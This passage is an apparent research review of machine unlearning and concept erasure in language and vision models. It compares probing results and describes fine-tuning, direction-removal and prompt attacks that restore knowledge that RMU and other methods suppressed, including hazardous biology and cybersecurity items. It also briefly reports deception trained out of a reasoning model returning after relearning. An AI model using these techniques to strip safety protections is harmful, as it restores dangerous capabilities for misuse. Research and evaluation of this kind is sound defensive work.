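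Researchers have tried to close the first gap with nonlinear erasure. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) shows that a suitable classifier can still partly recover properties after earlier nonlinear methods have been applied. Its method reduces a measure of statistical dependence that is zero only when the activations and the property are independent, and the paper tracks how much useful information is lost during erasure. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) proves that an eraser removes a property completely, and nothing else, if its output is independent of the property and a decoder can rebuild the original activations from that output plus the property. Training on a finite sample may not meet either condition. The proof also assumes that the property is independent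 of everything worth keeping, but hazardous biology is probably not independent of the ordinary biology related to it.

*LEACE* conjectures that it is generally impossible to block every nonlinear probe without destroying useful information, unless one knows in detail how the data was generated. In the worst case, the activations could hold the property in encrypted form.

### Present, used and recoverable

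Activations can contain information that the model doesn't use, such as phrase boundaries in BERT's last layer. Information can also be absent from the activations, and therefore unused, but recoverable by changing the weights, like the founding year behind the closed gate. Probing tests whether information is present, and amnesic probing tests whether the model currently uses it, but neither tests what the model could do after retraining.

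Canby and colleagues make a similar distinction in defending causal probing, which includes both erasing a property and switching it to another value. Earlier critics had shown that fine-tuned models could still use erased information. That finding is irrelevant to a researcher who wants to explain how an existing model works, but it is the main concern for a developer who expects attackers to fine-tune the weights.

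In *LEACE*, researchers erased gender from BERT's activations on short biographies and passed the result to a classifier that predicted each person's profession. A measure of how differently the classifier treated men and women in the same profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. When they retrained the classifier on the erased activations, still only to predict professions, the measure rose to 0.158. Erasing gender over the whole dataset can leave it readable within a profession, which may explain the rise.

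Amnesic probing also leaves the model's weights unchanged. It edits only the activations while the model runs, so switching the edit off restores the model's original behavior. A developer could make an edit to the last layer permanent by multiplying the output weights by P. However, the earlier layers would still compute the property, and retraining the output weights could restore access to it.

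*LEACE* introduces concept scrubbing, which erases a property at every layer in turn to stop later layers from recomputing it. Scrubbing parts of speech from a LLaMA model with 7 billion weights raised its prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while random erasure made no difference. In a Pythia model of similar size, the loss rose from 0.64 to 3.57. That is worse than the 2.66 of a baseline that uses only how common each token is, so scrubbing probably damaged more than the model's use of parts of speech. The method erases only linearly encoded information, and the paper leaves open whether a model trained under such constraints would learn to encode the property nonlinearly.

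### When erasing changes nothing

If erasing a property leaves behaviour unchanged, the model may not use that property, or, as Barez and colleagues warn, it may have a second copy of the information or another way to reach the same output. The researcher may also have chosen the wrong layer or position, or inputs that do not require the knowledge. The result shows only that the model did not need one particular encoding on the inputs tested.

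An unlearned model may already answer hazardous questions at chance. Its score then has almost no room to fall, so erasing information will make little difference whether or not the weights still hold the answers. A null result from amnesic probing is therefore almost no evidence that the capability is absent. A positive result is more informative. If erasing a property damages an ability more than random erasure does, and restoring the property repairs it, the model had the information and was using it.

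The BERT experiments also show that poor performance doesn't prove a model has lost knowledge. After INLP, a linear probe on the last layer barely beat the baseline for coarse parts of speech, and word accuracy had fallen from 94% to 62%. An auditor who saw only these results might have concluded that BERT had lost its knowledge of parts of speech, although every weight was unchanged. RMU also disturbs the activations that later layers depend on, so a failed probe and a low score after RMU could mean that the knowledge is still in the weights but the rest of the model can no longer use it.

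## What probes find in models after unlearning

After unlearning, a model usually does badly on questions about its forget set. When researchers probe its activations, they sometimes recover the information almost as well as before and sometimes recover almost none of it. The result depends largely on where the unlearning method acts and what the probe has to predict, so it doesn't reliably show how much knowledge the weights still hold.

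### Clean outputs, readable activations

In *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026) made image classifiers forget whole classes, such as airplanes. They then froze each network and trained a linear probe on its last hidden layer, using images from every class, including the forgotten ones. The table shows accuracy on the forgotten class for networks that forgot one of the 10 classes in CIFAR-10 or one of the 100 in CIFAR-100, two standard sets of small photographs.

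| Network | CIFAR-10, output | CIFAR-10, probe | CIFAR-100, output | CIFAR-100, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 94.0% | 74.4% | 75.0% |
| Never exposed to the class | 0% | 77.4% | 0% | 85.2% |
| Random labels | 0% | 92.5% | 0% | 79.0% |
| NegGrad+ | 0% | 67.1% | 0% | 67.2% |
| UNSIR with tied weights | 12.9% | 31.2% | 21.0% | 35.2% |

The random-labels method tries to make a network forget a class by training it on wrong labels for that class. After this training on CIFAR-10, the network never recognised the class, but a probe still identified 92% of the class's images.

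The explanation lies in the last layer, which has a vector of weights for each class. The network multiplies its activations by each vector and picks the class with the highest score. In a fully trained classifier, the activations for class k cluster around an average μ_k, and the weight vector w_k points the same way. Gao and colleagues prove that in an idealised network whose average activations stay fixed, unlearning with NegGrad, which pushes up the loss on the forgotten class, changes the vector to

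w_k = −(1 − γ) μ_k

with γ between 0 and 1. An image of the forgotten class now gets a negative score for its own class, so the network never picks it, although its activations are the same as before. Real networks can forget this way too. When the researchers let the random-labels method change only the last layer on CIFAR-10, accuracy fell to zero on the forgotten class and stayed at 93.4% on the others, slightly better than when the method could change every layer. All the earlier layers still had their original weights.

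However, the 92% figure overstates what was left behind. Even though the never-exposed network had never seen the class, a probe on it identified 77% of the class's images on CIFAR-10. The probe learned the class from its own labelled examples, using general visual features that the network had picked up from other classes. Only the excess over 77% suggests that anything survived unlearning. On CIFAR-100 there was no excess, since the never-exposed network scored higher than the original. When ten CIFAR-100 classes were forgotten instead of one, the never-exposed network scored lower, as expected, with 61% compared to 72% after random labels.

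*Suppression is not Deletion* (2026) applied four unlearning methods to code-writing language models with about 7 billion weights, to stop them using deprecated library functions. Linear probes on the models' activations could still tell deprecated functions from current ones as well as before unlearning. But the probes only had to separate two categories, and they might have done so partly from the functions' names. A little fine-tuning made the models use the old functions again, in two model families and for two libraries, which is better evidence that the knowledge survived.

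### Dividing the information into removed and residual parts

Goel and colleagues try to measure how much information unlearning takes out. Let Y be 1 if a text belonged to the forget set and 0 if not, and let B and U be the activations of the original and unlearned models on that text. A technique called partial information decomposition splits what each model reveals about Y:

I(Y; B) = information only in B + shared information

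I(Y; U) = information only in U + shared information

The researchers count information found only in the original model as unlearned knowledge, and information shared by the original and unlearned models as residual knowledge. To estimate residual knowledge, they train a linear probe on the final layer of each model, with a penalty when the two probes disagree. They then subtract the probes' average loss from H(Y), the initial uncertainty about the label.

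The experiments tested models from three families on TOFU, a set of questions about 200 invented authors, and MUSE, which contains news articles and material about the Harry Potter books. The table gives the results in bits for an 8-billion-weight Llama model on TOFU, with a column for the sum. NPO (negative preference optimization) makes forget-set answers less likely than they were in the original model, and SimNPO is a simpler variant.

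| Method | Unlearned | Residual | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| Gradient difference | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.67 |
| NPO | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| SimNPO | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.81 |
| RMU | 0.81 | 0.08 | 0.89 |
| Never-exposed model | – | 0.002 | – |

The methods ranked in the same order in the other two families. Goel and colleagues also attacked the unlearned models, either by fine-tuning them on a few harmless examples or by removing a direction from their activations. Residual knowledge correlated with the success of fine-tuning at 0.60 to 0.71 and with that of removing a direction at 0.45 to 0.56. In every comparison, it correlated more strongly with attack success than a standard test of whether a model had trained on a text. But a correlation of 0.71 accounts for only about half of the variation in attack success, and a correlation of 0.45 accounts for about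 a fifth.

The estimates may be inaccurate. By the first equation, unlearned and residual knowledge should add up to I(Y; B), which depends only on the original model and so should be the same for every method. But the sum ranges from 0.63 to 0.89 bits across methods, and it varies by similar amounts in the other two families.

It is also unclear what the probes detect. The original model learned about all the authors before anyone chose which ones it should forget, so nothing in its weights marks the forget set. A probe could separate the forget-set texts from the others only by their content, such as the authors' names. But a never-exposed model receives the same names as input, which makes its residual of 0.002 bits hard to explain. RMU's low score is also odd, because pushing forget-set activations towards an unusual vector should make those texts easier to recognise.

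### Probes that look for answers in RMU models

Li and colleagues used probes to look for answers, whereas Goel and colleagues' probes only recognise forget-set texts. Li and colleagues' probes barely beat chance in either of the two unlearned models, Zephyr-7B and the larger Yi-34B, though the accuracies appear only in a graph. Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, repeated the test on Zephyr-7B and also found no meaningful information after RMU. They concluded that RMU removes knowledge robustly.

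Arditi and Chughtai (2024), in *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, compared the activations of the original and unlearned Zephyr-7B on hazardous prompts. In the unlearned model, the activations grew sharply at the eighth layer. They averaged the difference between the two models' activations to get one direction for biology and another for cybersecurity. When they stopped the unlearned model's layers from adding to its activations along these two directions, the model produced coherent text again and regained about 71% of the accuracy it had lost on the biology part of WMDP and 45% on the cybersecurity part.

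Based on the scores Li and colleagues reported for this model, recovering 71% of the lost accuracy would bring it back to about 54% in biology. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, so the return of such habits would not explain the whole recovery. The intervention could not have supplied the answers either, because it removed the same two directions for every question. The knowledge it restored must have been in the weights when the probes failed. Fine-tuning RMU models also restores much of their accuracy.

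### How a random direction defeats a probe

RMU's forget loss is the average squared distance between the activations z_j on forget-set text and a fixed target cu. Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk (2026), in *Forget What Comes Next*, split it into two terms, where z̄ is the average of the activations:

average of ‖z_j − cu‖² = ‖z̄ − cu‖² + average of ‖z_j − z̄‖²

The first term of the loss moves the average activation to the target. This would not stop a linear probe, because adding the same vector to every activation only shifts the probe's scores by a constant, which training the probe can correct. The second term shrinks the differences between texts. If the loss reached zero, every forget-set text would produce identical activations, so later layers would receive the same input for different facts and a probe would give the same answer to every question.

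Arditi and Chughtai's result implies that the collapse is incomplete in practice and that some information about the question survives. If the activations had been identical for every question, later layers could not have distinguished between questions even after the added direction was removed.

The answer is probably missing because the model never retrieves it. Early layers mostly represent the question, and later layers look up the answer. Language models of this kind rescale their activations before each layer's computation, so adding a very large vector shrinks everything else. If the vector is 20 times as large as the rest of the activations, the rest shrinks to about 5% of its usual size, and the later layers may no longer be able to use it. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) reports that RMU acts almost like a switch,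 distorting the activations for every token that follows a hazardous concept. On this account, a probe of the early layers fails because the model has not yet retrieved the answer, and a probe of the later layers fails because the distortion has prevented retrieval. RMU changes only three layers, so most of the weights that would retrieve the answer are untouched.

This explanation is incomplete, since 29% of the lost accuracy in biology and 55% in cybersecurity did not come back. Arditi and Chughtai suggest that RMU repurposed some neurons that had processed hazardous text to write the random vector, which would have destroyed the neurons' original contribution. Their preliminary tests of this idea were inconclusive.

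Results for another method, ELM (Erasure of Language Memory), depended heavily on the prompt. When Jang and colleagues put irrelevant Hindi text before the WMDP biology questions, the accuracy of a model unlearned with ELM rose from about 30% to 57.3%, compared with 66.5% for the original model. Probes of its activations also began to succeed. Since the weights had not changed, probes on the plain questions had missed knowledge the model still had. Adding the Hindi text did not work on RMU.

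An unlearning method that trains a model on its outputs can succeed by changing only the last steps of the computation, which leaves earlier activations readable. A method that trains on the activations changes what a probe reads. Shkabrii and colleagues take this further with PINT, which trains the final layer's activations to be statistically independent of the next token in forget-set text. They prove that the model's ability to reproduce the text, beyond lucky guesses, is at most a model-dependent constant times the square root of the remaining dependence. If a probe of that layer then failed, it would mainly confirm that the training had met its objective. The bound does not limit what the model could do after more training.

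### Residual knowledge near zero as a certificate

Goel and colleagues suggest that residual knowledge close to zero could serve as "a robust certificate of unlearning", although they acknowledge that they cannot give certified guarantees. Their estimate is a lower bound, because the true amount of shared information depends on the lowest loss that any pair of agreeing probes could reach. Linear or undertrained probes have a higher loss, which lowers the estimate. Goel and colleagues consider a lower bound a practical strength in an audit, whose main purpose is to detect risk. That is reasonable when a model fails the audit, but a certificate would need an upper bound.

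RMU had the lowest residual of the five methods in all three families, between 0.07 and 0.09 bits, so it would have passed a threshold of 0.1 bits in each. Yet knowledge does come back after RMU. The comparison is imperfect because the residuals were measured on invented authors and the recovery on WMDP. A threshold near the never-exposed model's 0.002 bits would reject RMU, but the estimates hardly seem precise enough to use one, since their sums differ by 0.26 bits.

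A low average can also hide individual failures. After one unlearning run, the probe's probability that a question belonged to the forget set fell from 0.95 to 0.17 for one invented author, but only from 0.92 to 0.85 for another. Even a residual of exactly zero would not rule out the closed-gate case, in which the weights still store an answer but no activation depends on it.

### Matching a model that never had the knowledge

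Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision Models Truly Forget?*, propose to certify forgetting by comparison with a never-exposed model. They designed their framework, Mirage, for vertical federated learning, in which several organisations hold different parts of the same records and share activations instead of raw data. It uses four measures:

- the accuracy of a linear probe that separates the forgotten class from the others
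- centered kernel alignment (CKA), which is 1 when two models arrange the same inputs in the same way, apart from rotation and scale
- separability, the squared distance between the average activations of forgotten and retained data, divided by their total spread
- the probe's accuracy at several depths

For each measure D, the unlearned model has to satisfy

|D(unlearned) − D(never exposed)| ≤ ε

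The table shows two cases in which the unlearned network's output accuracy on the forgotten class was zero. CKA here measures similarity to the original network.

| Images | Network | Accuracy on other classes | Probe | CKA | Separability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays (COVID-19) | Never exposed | 92.8% | 79.2% | 0.981 | 0.031 |
| Chest X-rays (COVID-19) | Boundary unlearning | 77.9% | 94.7% | 0.957 | 0.115 |
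| Brain scans | Never exposed | 99.1% | 79.8% | 0.978 | 0.176 |
| Brain scans | Few-shot unlearning | 33.3% | 79.9% | 0.816 | 0.354 |

Boundary unlearning, which shifts the network's decision boundaries, fails the comparison because a probe identifies the forgotten class much more accurately than it does in the never-exposed network. On the brain scans, however, the probe's accuracy is almost the same for both networks, but the unlearned network has lost most of its ability to classify anything. The other measures reveal this difference, which is a good reason to use several. CKA alone would be weak evidence, because on the X-rays it places the boundary-unlearned network further from the original than the never-exposed network is, even though a probe recovers more from the boundary-unlearned network.

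Because the criterion uses an absolute difference, it also rejects a model that reveals too little. RMU would probably fail for this reason, since it produces nearly identical activations of enormous size on hazardous biology texts, whereas a model never trained on hazardous biology would process them with ordinary activations. Yu and colleagues associate revealing less than a never-exposed model with a collapse of the whole network, but Gao and colleagues count it as progress. Gao and colleagues' remedy ties each class's weights to its average activations, so that unlearning cannot succeed by turning the weights around. Combined with UNSIR, it cut probe accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 31%, compared with 77% for a never-exposed model, while accuracy on the other classes stayed at 92%. The network had not collapsed, but it still differed from one that had never seen the class.

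A match between an unlearned network and a never-exposed one means little if the measures could not have revealed a difference. When Yu and colleagues had networks forget randomly chosen images instead of whole classes, their probes scored about 50%, which is chance, for every unlearning method and for the never-exposed network. Even ordinary fine-tuning on the retained data, which leaves a network almost unchanged, would have passed that part of the test. Never-exposed models trained from different random starting points also differ somewhat, so the tolerance ε has to allow for that, and any trace smaller than ε would go unnoticed.

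If the measures are sensitive enough, a match on all four would rule out forgetting that happens only in the last layer. It would show that, on the inputs tested, a linear probe can recover about as much from the activations as it could if the model had never had the knowledge. The weights might still not be equivalent, because different weights can produce the same activations. Lee and colleagues trained a model to match the outputs of one never exposed to the knowledge, and it still relearned the lost knowledge quickly.

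The comparison also requires a model that was never exposed to the hazardous data. For a large language model, this means repeating the original training without that data, and a developer who had done so could release the new model instead. The method is therefore more useful for testing unlearning techniques on small models than for certifying a particular large one.

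## How much returns when an unlearned model is fine-tuned

In most published tests, fine-tuning has restored nearly all the knowledge that unlearning seemed to remove. Several methods published in 2026 resist fine-tuning for longer, but an attack can fail even when the knowledge is still in the model.

### Training on some facts to recover others

In Deeb and Roger's test, the developer unlearns two groups of independent facts, T and V, and the attacker then fine-tunes the model on T and measures its accuracy on V. The idea is that training on T undoes a general habit of withholding this kind of fact, and that V comes back with it. In their notation, the developer is looking for the unlearning method

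U* = argmin_U max_Attack E[Accuracy_V(Attack_T(U_{T∪V}(θ)))]

which is the method that leaves V least accessible to the strongest attack. The maximum covers every possible attack. Deeb and Roger ran one, retraining on T, so their results are a lower limit on what an attacker could recover.

Most of their experiments used Llama 3 8B, an open model with 8 billion weights, and four datasets:

| Dataset | Contents | How the model learned it |
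|---|---|---|
| Years | Major events of the 20th century and their dates | Original training |
| MMLU | Academic questions, grouped into ten categories with little in common | Original training |
| WMDP-Deduped | 785 biology and cybersecurity questions, after heavy filtering for overlap | Original training |
| Random Birthdays | Invented names with random years of birth | Fine-tuning by the researchers |

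The three unlearning methods were gradient difference, RMU and random incorrect answer, which trains the model on false statements made from the wrong choices. Deeb and Roger unlearned the facts as plain text but attacked and tested with multiple-choice questions, so a method could not succeed by suppressing a single format. They made each method as strong as they could while keeping the loss of accuracy on retained knowledge to 5% or less. They tried six learning rates for the attack and kept the best result.

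On the three datasets from original training, the recovery rate was at least 88% for every method. The recovery rate is the unlearned model's accuracy on V divided by the original model's accuracy after the same training. This accounts for anything the training teaches about the format, but not for guessing. If the original model scored 70%, a model with no knowledge would have a recovery rate of 36%, because it would guess a quarter of the answers correctly. A recovery rate of 88% would then mean a score of 62%, or about four-fifths of the original model's accuracy above chance.

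Deeb and Roger tested whether the methods failed only because they also had to preserve the model's other abilities. They strengthened RMU on the Years dataset until accuracy on retained knowledge fell to 25%, which is chance, but fine-tuning on T still recovered most of the forgotten dates. They also attacked the unlearned Zephyr-7B that Li and colleagues had released, and recovered most of its lost accuracy.

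### The exception for recently taught facts

On Random Birthdays, RMU again had a high recovery rate, but gradient difference and random incorrect answer had rates below 35%. Since the original model cannot score more than 100%, accuracy on V was also below 35% for both methods. A model that had never seen the birthdays reached 31.2% after the same training, and the margin of error is about 5 points. By this test, the two methods left almost no knowledge of the birthdays in the model.

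Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes superficial changes that are easy to reverse. They tested only one such dataset, but the result is a reason to be cautious about benchmarks like TOFU, which teach a model invented facts and then measure how well an unlearning method removes them. A method could do well on such a benchmark and still fail to remove hazardous knowledge from a model's original training.

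In an early draft of Deeb and Roger's paper, a few names appeared twice with different birthdays, and the attack recovered the information. After a reviewer asked about duplicates, they replaced them, and most of the recovery disappeared.

To test whether their attack could miss knowledge that was definitely present, the researchers built a model that hid individual people's birthdays. They first taught it the birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, until it scored 98%. They then made it unlearn some of the birthdays by training only the second half. The retain set consisted of other people's birthdays, so the model could not simply suppress all birthdays. Accuracy was then 35% on the forgotten birthdays and 82% on the others. Training on T quickly raised accuracy on the forgotten birthdays to 83%.

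That is good evidence that the attack can undo selective hiding. However, the experiment hid all the facts in the same half of the network, so it did not test the attack on a method that hides each fact in a different part of the model. Deeb and Roger concede that such a method might defeat the attack.

### Five examples, and whether fine-tuning sets a ceiling

*An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, published a month before Deeb and Roger's paper, showed how little training it took to reverse RMU. The researchers fine-tuned unlearned models on 5 to 1,000 examples from the forget set, the retain set or Wikipedia. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) report that fine-tuning on five examples, which they describe as coming from the retain set, raised an RMU model's score on WMDP biology from 29.9%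 to 62.4%. The original model had scored 64.4%, so five examples, too few to contain the answers to the test's more than 1,200 questions, restored 94% of the lost accuracy.

If fine-tuning is generally the strongest attack, a developer could treat what it recovers as an upper limit on what prompts or other methods would extract. According to Feng and colleagues, *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) suggests that the success of fine-tuning attacks tends to bound that of adversarial prompts and probing. Feng and colleagues make the same claim without "tends to", because changing the weights gives an attacker the most flexibility.

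The flexibility argument applies to the best possible fine-tuning attack, but a researcher measures only a particular one. If that attack restores a model's full score, a prompt can add little more. An attack that restores nothing because the researcher chose poor settings doesn't show any limit on what a prompt could restore. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* also warns that defences built specifically to resist tampering "can be easily undone".

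### What a sweep of learning rates found

The learning rate is easy to get wrong. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) attacked nine altered versions of Llama-3.1-8B at five learning rates each. They trained on WMDP biology and stopped once the score passed 60%. The table shows the average final score over three runs for some of the models. RepNoise and TAR are defences designed to resist fine-tuning, and SAM is a training technique meant to make unlearning harder to reverse.

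| Model | Before the attack | Lowest rate | Second-lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not unlearned | 48.2% | 60.7% | 65.1% | 60.9% |
| ELM | 20.4% | 60.7% | 63.5% | 67.1% |
| RMU | 25.9% | 55.8% | 62.5% | 65.1% |
| NPO with SAM | 27.5% | 45.6% | 60.5% | 65.1% |
| RepNoise | 32.5% | 46.8% | 62.9% | 65.0% |
| TAR | 29.0% | 30.7% | 60.9% | 61.8% |

TAR's score had barely moved after 510 training steps at the lowest learning rate, but at the next rate it passed 60% after about 126 steps. Of the nine altered models, only ELM passed 60% at the lowest rate, so a researcher who tried only that rate would have concluded that the other eight resisted fine-tuning. All nine passed 60% at each of the three highest rates. Deeb and Roger similarly had to search more widely with RepNoise than in their other experiments before they recovered as much accuracy as they got from fine-tuning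 the original model.

None of these methods kept the score down in the sweep, but the sweep doesn't show how much of the final score came from hidden knowledge. The target of 60% is higher than the 48.2% that Llama scored before any unlearning or attack. A model that O'Brien and colleagues trained on filtered data also reached 61.8% at the highest rate, so the attack must also have taught the models something.

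### Methods that claim to resist

Some newer methods do much better against Deeb and Roger's attack, in which the training data does not contain the answers. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, start from the fact that a model's activations vary a great deal along a few directions, the dominant components, and only slightly along many others, the minor components. They found that unlearning mostly shifts activations along the dominant components, and that relearning often reverses more than 90% of the shift there. Their method, minor component unlearning (MCU), therefore removes the dominant components before it computes the loss:

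P(h) = h − Σ⟨h, v_k⟩v_k

The sum runs over K directions v_k: the direction of the average activation and the K − 1 directions along which activations vary most. The loss depends on what remains outside these directions, which steers unlearning towards the minor components.

MCU works best when combined with other methods. MLP breaking is a loss that, like circuit breaking, pushes activations away from their original directions. CIR (collapse of irrelevant representations) is an earlier technique that filters widely shared directions out of the weight updates. The table shows Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on V before and after the attack, measured as the average probability of the right answer.

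| Method | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64.0% | 57.6% | 68.4% |
| RMU | 26.7% → 49.8% | 28.7% → 54.6% | 33.0% → 64.3% |
| MLP breaking | 29.9% → 58.8% | 27.3% → 55.8% | 27.0% → 51.5% |
| MLP breaking, CIR | 22.1% → 29.7% | 20.2% → 37.2% | 32.7% → 39.4% |
| MLP breaking, CIR, MCU | 22.8% → 26.4% | 25.9% → 31.6% | 25.9% → 30.9% |

The full combination kept the biology score close to chance after up to 100 passes through the training data, and the model's MMLU score fell only from 65.1% to 64.5%. CIR provided most of the protection. Without it, adding MCU to MLP breaking lowered the biology score after the attack only from 58.8% to 57.5%. On cybersecurity, replacing MCU with SAM lowered the score further, to 28.5%.

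The small differences in the table are weak evidence. The biology set had 144 questions, so V had only about 29. Xiao and colleagues also chose K partly for low accuracy after relearning, which favors their method, although on biology any K from 4 to 32 gave similar results. Neither the small sample nor the choice of K could explain the large gap between 26% and the original 64%.

They also tried a stronger attack, in which the attacker has the original model and trains the unlearned model to reproduce the original's activations on T. The biology score reached 28.0% and the cybersecurity score 28.7%. This attack is a useful check on a method that works by changing activations, although nobody who had the original model would need it. In similar tests on two other models, Gemma2-9B and Qwen3-8B, scores after the ordinary attack were between 24% and 36%.

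BLADE resists prompts but not fine-tuning. It trains a model to be more uncertain about each token of forget-set text until the uncertainty reaches a set level. *BLADE* (Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee, 2026) reports that two jailbreak prompts extracted answers about TOFU's invented authors in under 3% of attempts. But after one pass of fine-tuning on the forget set, a score that combines forgetting with general usefulness fell by 69% on average. The score for PDU, a rival method, fell by 61%. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues list BLADE's vulnerability to fine-tuning as a limitation. Because the attacker trained on the same answers used in the test, the drop does not show whether BLADE had hidden the facts or removed them.

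Later in 2026, *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* tested a defence called BECON on Zephyr-7B. After relearning on 60 samples, a model unlearned with NPO alone scored 63% on WMDP biology, about the same as Zephyr-7B without unlearning. With BECON added, it scored 36%. *RepSelect* (2026), which also claims resistance to relearning, similarly found that NPO offered almost none. After the attack, Llama-3.1-8B unlearned with NPO scored 0.511 on biology, compared with 0.517 without unlearning.

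An attack with sixty samples is small, and resistance can disappear abruptly as the number of samples grows. *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026) trained a tendency to deceive out of QwQ, a reasoning model, and hardened the result against relearning. An attack with ten training pairs brought deception back in about 4% of held-out cases, while one with twenty-five pairs brought it back in about 85%. The paper removed a behavior rather than knowledge, but a knowledge test that stopped at ten examples could overstate resistance in the same way.

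### When fine-tuning recovers nothing

A failed fine-tuning attack is strong evidence that knowledge is gone only if the attack would probably have succeeded had the knowledge been there. Against SpecDef, a defence by Rosati and colleagues, the attack had almost no chance of succeeding. They started from the ELM model, which had scored above 60% after fine-tuning at all five learning rates. SpecDef greatly enlarges a few of the strongest directions in some weight matrices and adds layers that cancel the effect, so the model's outputs barely change but training becomes unstable. At every learning rate tested, the attack wrecked the model within about ten steps, and the score stayed below 20%. SpecDef had removed no knowledge, and Rosati and colleagues prove that a skilled attacker can undo it.

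Damage from unlearning can also make knowledge look removed, because a damaged model may be unable to relearn. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) attacked 11 unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B. The RMU version regained 27 percentage points, while models whose general behavior had already collapsed regained little. A low score after the attack can therefore be mistaken for removal unless the researcher also checks that the model can still learn. Deeb and Roger's design makes this check easy. If the model can still learn, accuracy on T, the facts used for fine-tuning, should rise even if accuracy on V, the held-out facts, does not. If neither rises, the result is little evidence about what the model knows.

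How much returns also depends on the training data. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) compared attacks that used the retain set, the forget set or both. Using both recovered the most from every unlearning method, and some models that seemed robust to training on the retain set recovered most of the forgotten content when the attacker added forget-set data. Format has an effect even when the content is the same. Feng and colleagues unlearned one model with multiple-choice questions and another with ordinary text, then fine-tuned each on both formats. Relearning tended to need fewer examples when its format matched the one used for unlearning. An outside auditor may not know which format that was.

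Xiao and colleagues' results are harder to interpret because their explanation resembles the case that Deeb and Roger warned about. In their explanation, minor components carry details specific to each example, so training on T provides no consistent signal for restoring those details in V. The attack would therefore fail whether unlearning had destroyed the facts in V or had only disturbed each one in a different way. Both outcomes would stop an attacker who has only related material and a similar budget, but the facts are removed only in the first case. Repeating Deeb and Roger's birthday experiment on a model built to hide each person's birthday in a different layer could show how often the attack misses facts hidden this way.

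## Relearning speed as a measure, and the risk of teaching during the test

The recovery rate measures how much knowledge returns after relearning. Researchers also measure how quickly it returns, because they assume a model relearns what it once knew faster than it learns something new. This is often true, but a model can also appear to recover quickly because it learned something new during the test, or recover slowly because someone made it hard to train.

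### Savings, from syllables to robots

In 1885 the German psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus published experiments in which he memorised lists of meaningless syllables, waited, and then memorised them again. Even when he could no longer recite a list, he usually needed less time to relearn it than he had needed at first. He called the difference savings:

savings = 1 − (effort to relearn / effort to learn the first time)

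After a month, his savings were still about a fifth.

In neural networks, relearning speed is measured in training steps instead of time. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) trained robot-control models on one task after another, then retrained them on tasks where their performance had dropped. Pi0, a large model already trained on images, text and robot data, regained its best performance in 6% to 11% of the original number of steps, a savings of around 90%. A small model trained from scratch needed 33% of the original steps on one group of tasks, but 136% to 187% on the other three, which means it relearned those more slowly than it had first learned them.

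These figures do not measure memory alone. When Pi0 relearned a task, it started from a version that had also learned the next task in the series, and some of its speed may have come from that extra training. A better comparison would be a model trained on the same series without the forgotten task.

### Measures in use

Relearning speed is how little training an unlearned model needs to reach a chosen level of performance on the knowledge it was meant to lose. Researchers measure it in several ways, which the table lists alongside the recovery rate for comparison.

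| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Steps to a threshold | Training steps until performance reaches a set level |
| Examples to a threshold | Different training examples needed to reach that level |
| Relearning convergence delay | Error above the lowest reachable error, added up over all training steps |
| Recovery steps ratio | Steps to recover, divided by the original number of training steps |
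| Recovery rate | Accuracy after relearning, divided by the original model's accuracy after the same training |

The first two depend on where the researcher sets the threshold. *Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026) sets it at half the probability that the original model gave to the right answers, averaged over held-out questions. If a model has not reached the threshold when the attack ends, the researcher knows only that it needs more steps than the attack used.

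Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, avoid thresholds by adding up the error:

delay = Σ (E_t − E_min), for steps t = 0 to K

Here E_t is the error on the forget set after t steps, and E_min is the error of a model fully trained on that set. Quicker relearning lowers the total, but so does a lower starting error. Suppose the excess error, E_t − E_min, shrinks by 10% at every step. Over a long run the total comes to ten times the starting excess, so a model that starts with twice the excess error has twice the total, even though it relearns at the same pace.

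### Correcting a score for guessing

Take the RMU model that five examples brought from 29.9% to 62.4% on WMDP biology, close to the original model's 64.4%. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, the researchers did not give the original model the same fine-tuning, so its ordinary score has to serve as the ceiling. The plain ratio is

62.4 / 64.4 = 97%

Subtracting the 25% that guessing would score from both numbers gives

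(62.4 − 25) / (64.4 − 25) = 95%

The correction makes a large difference when recovery is low and very little when it is almost complete. Before the fine-tuning, the RMU model's plain ratio was already 46%, while its corrected ratio was 12%. A model that scored 60% before unlearning and had no knowledge left would still have a plain ratio of 25/60, or 42%, but its corrected ratio would be zero.

Even 25% may be too low a floor, because fine-tuning might teach a model to choose the longest answer, which scores 46%. The next table applies both floors to three models that the researchers fine-tuned on five examples each. One had received only safety training with DPO (direct preference optimization), which taught it to refuse hazardous questions.

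| Original protection | Score after five examples | Plain ratio | Above 25% | Above 46% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 62.4% | 97% | 95% | 89% |
| DPO | 57.3% | 89% | 82% | 61% |
| NPO | 47.4% | 74% | 57% | 8% |

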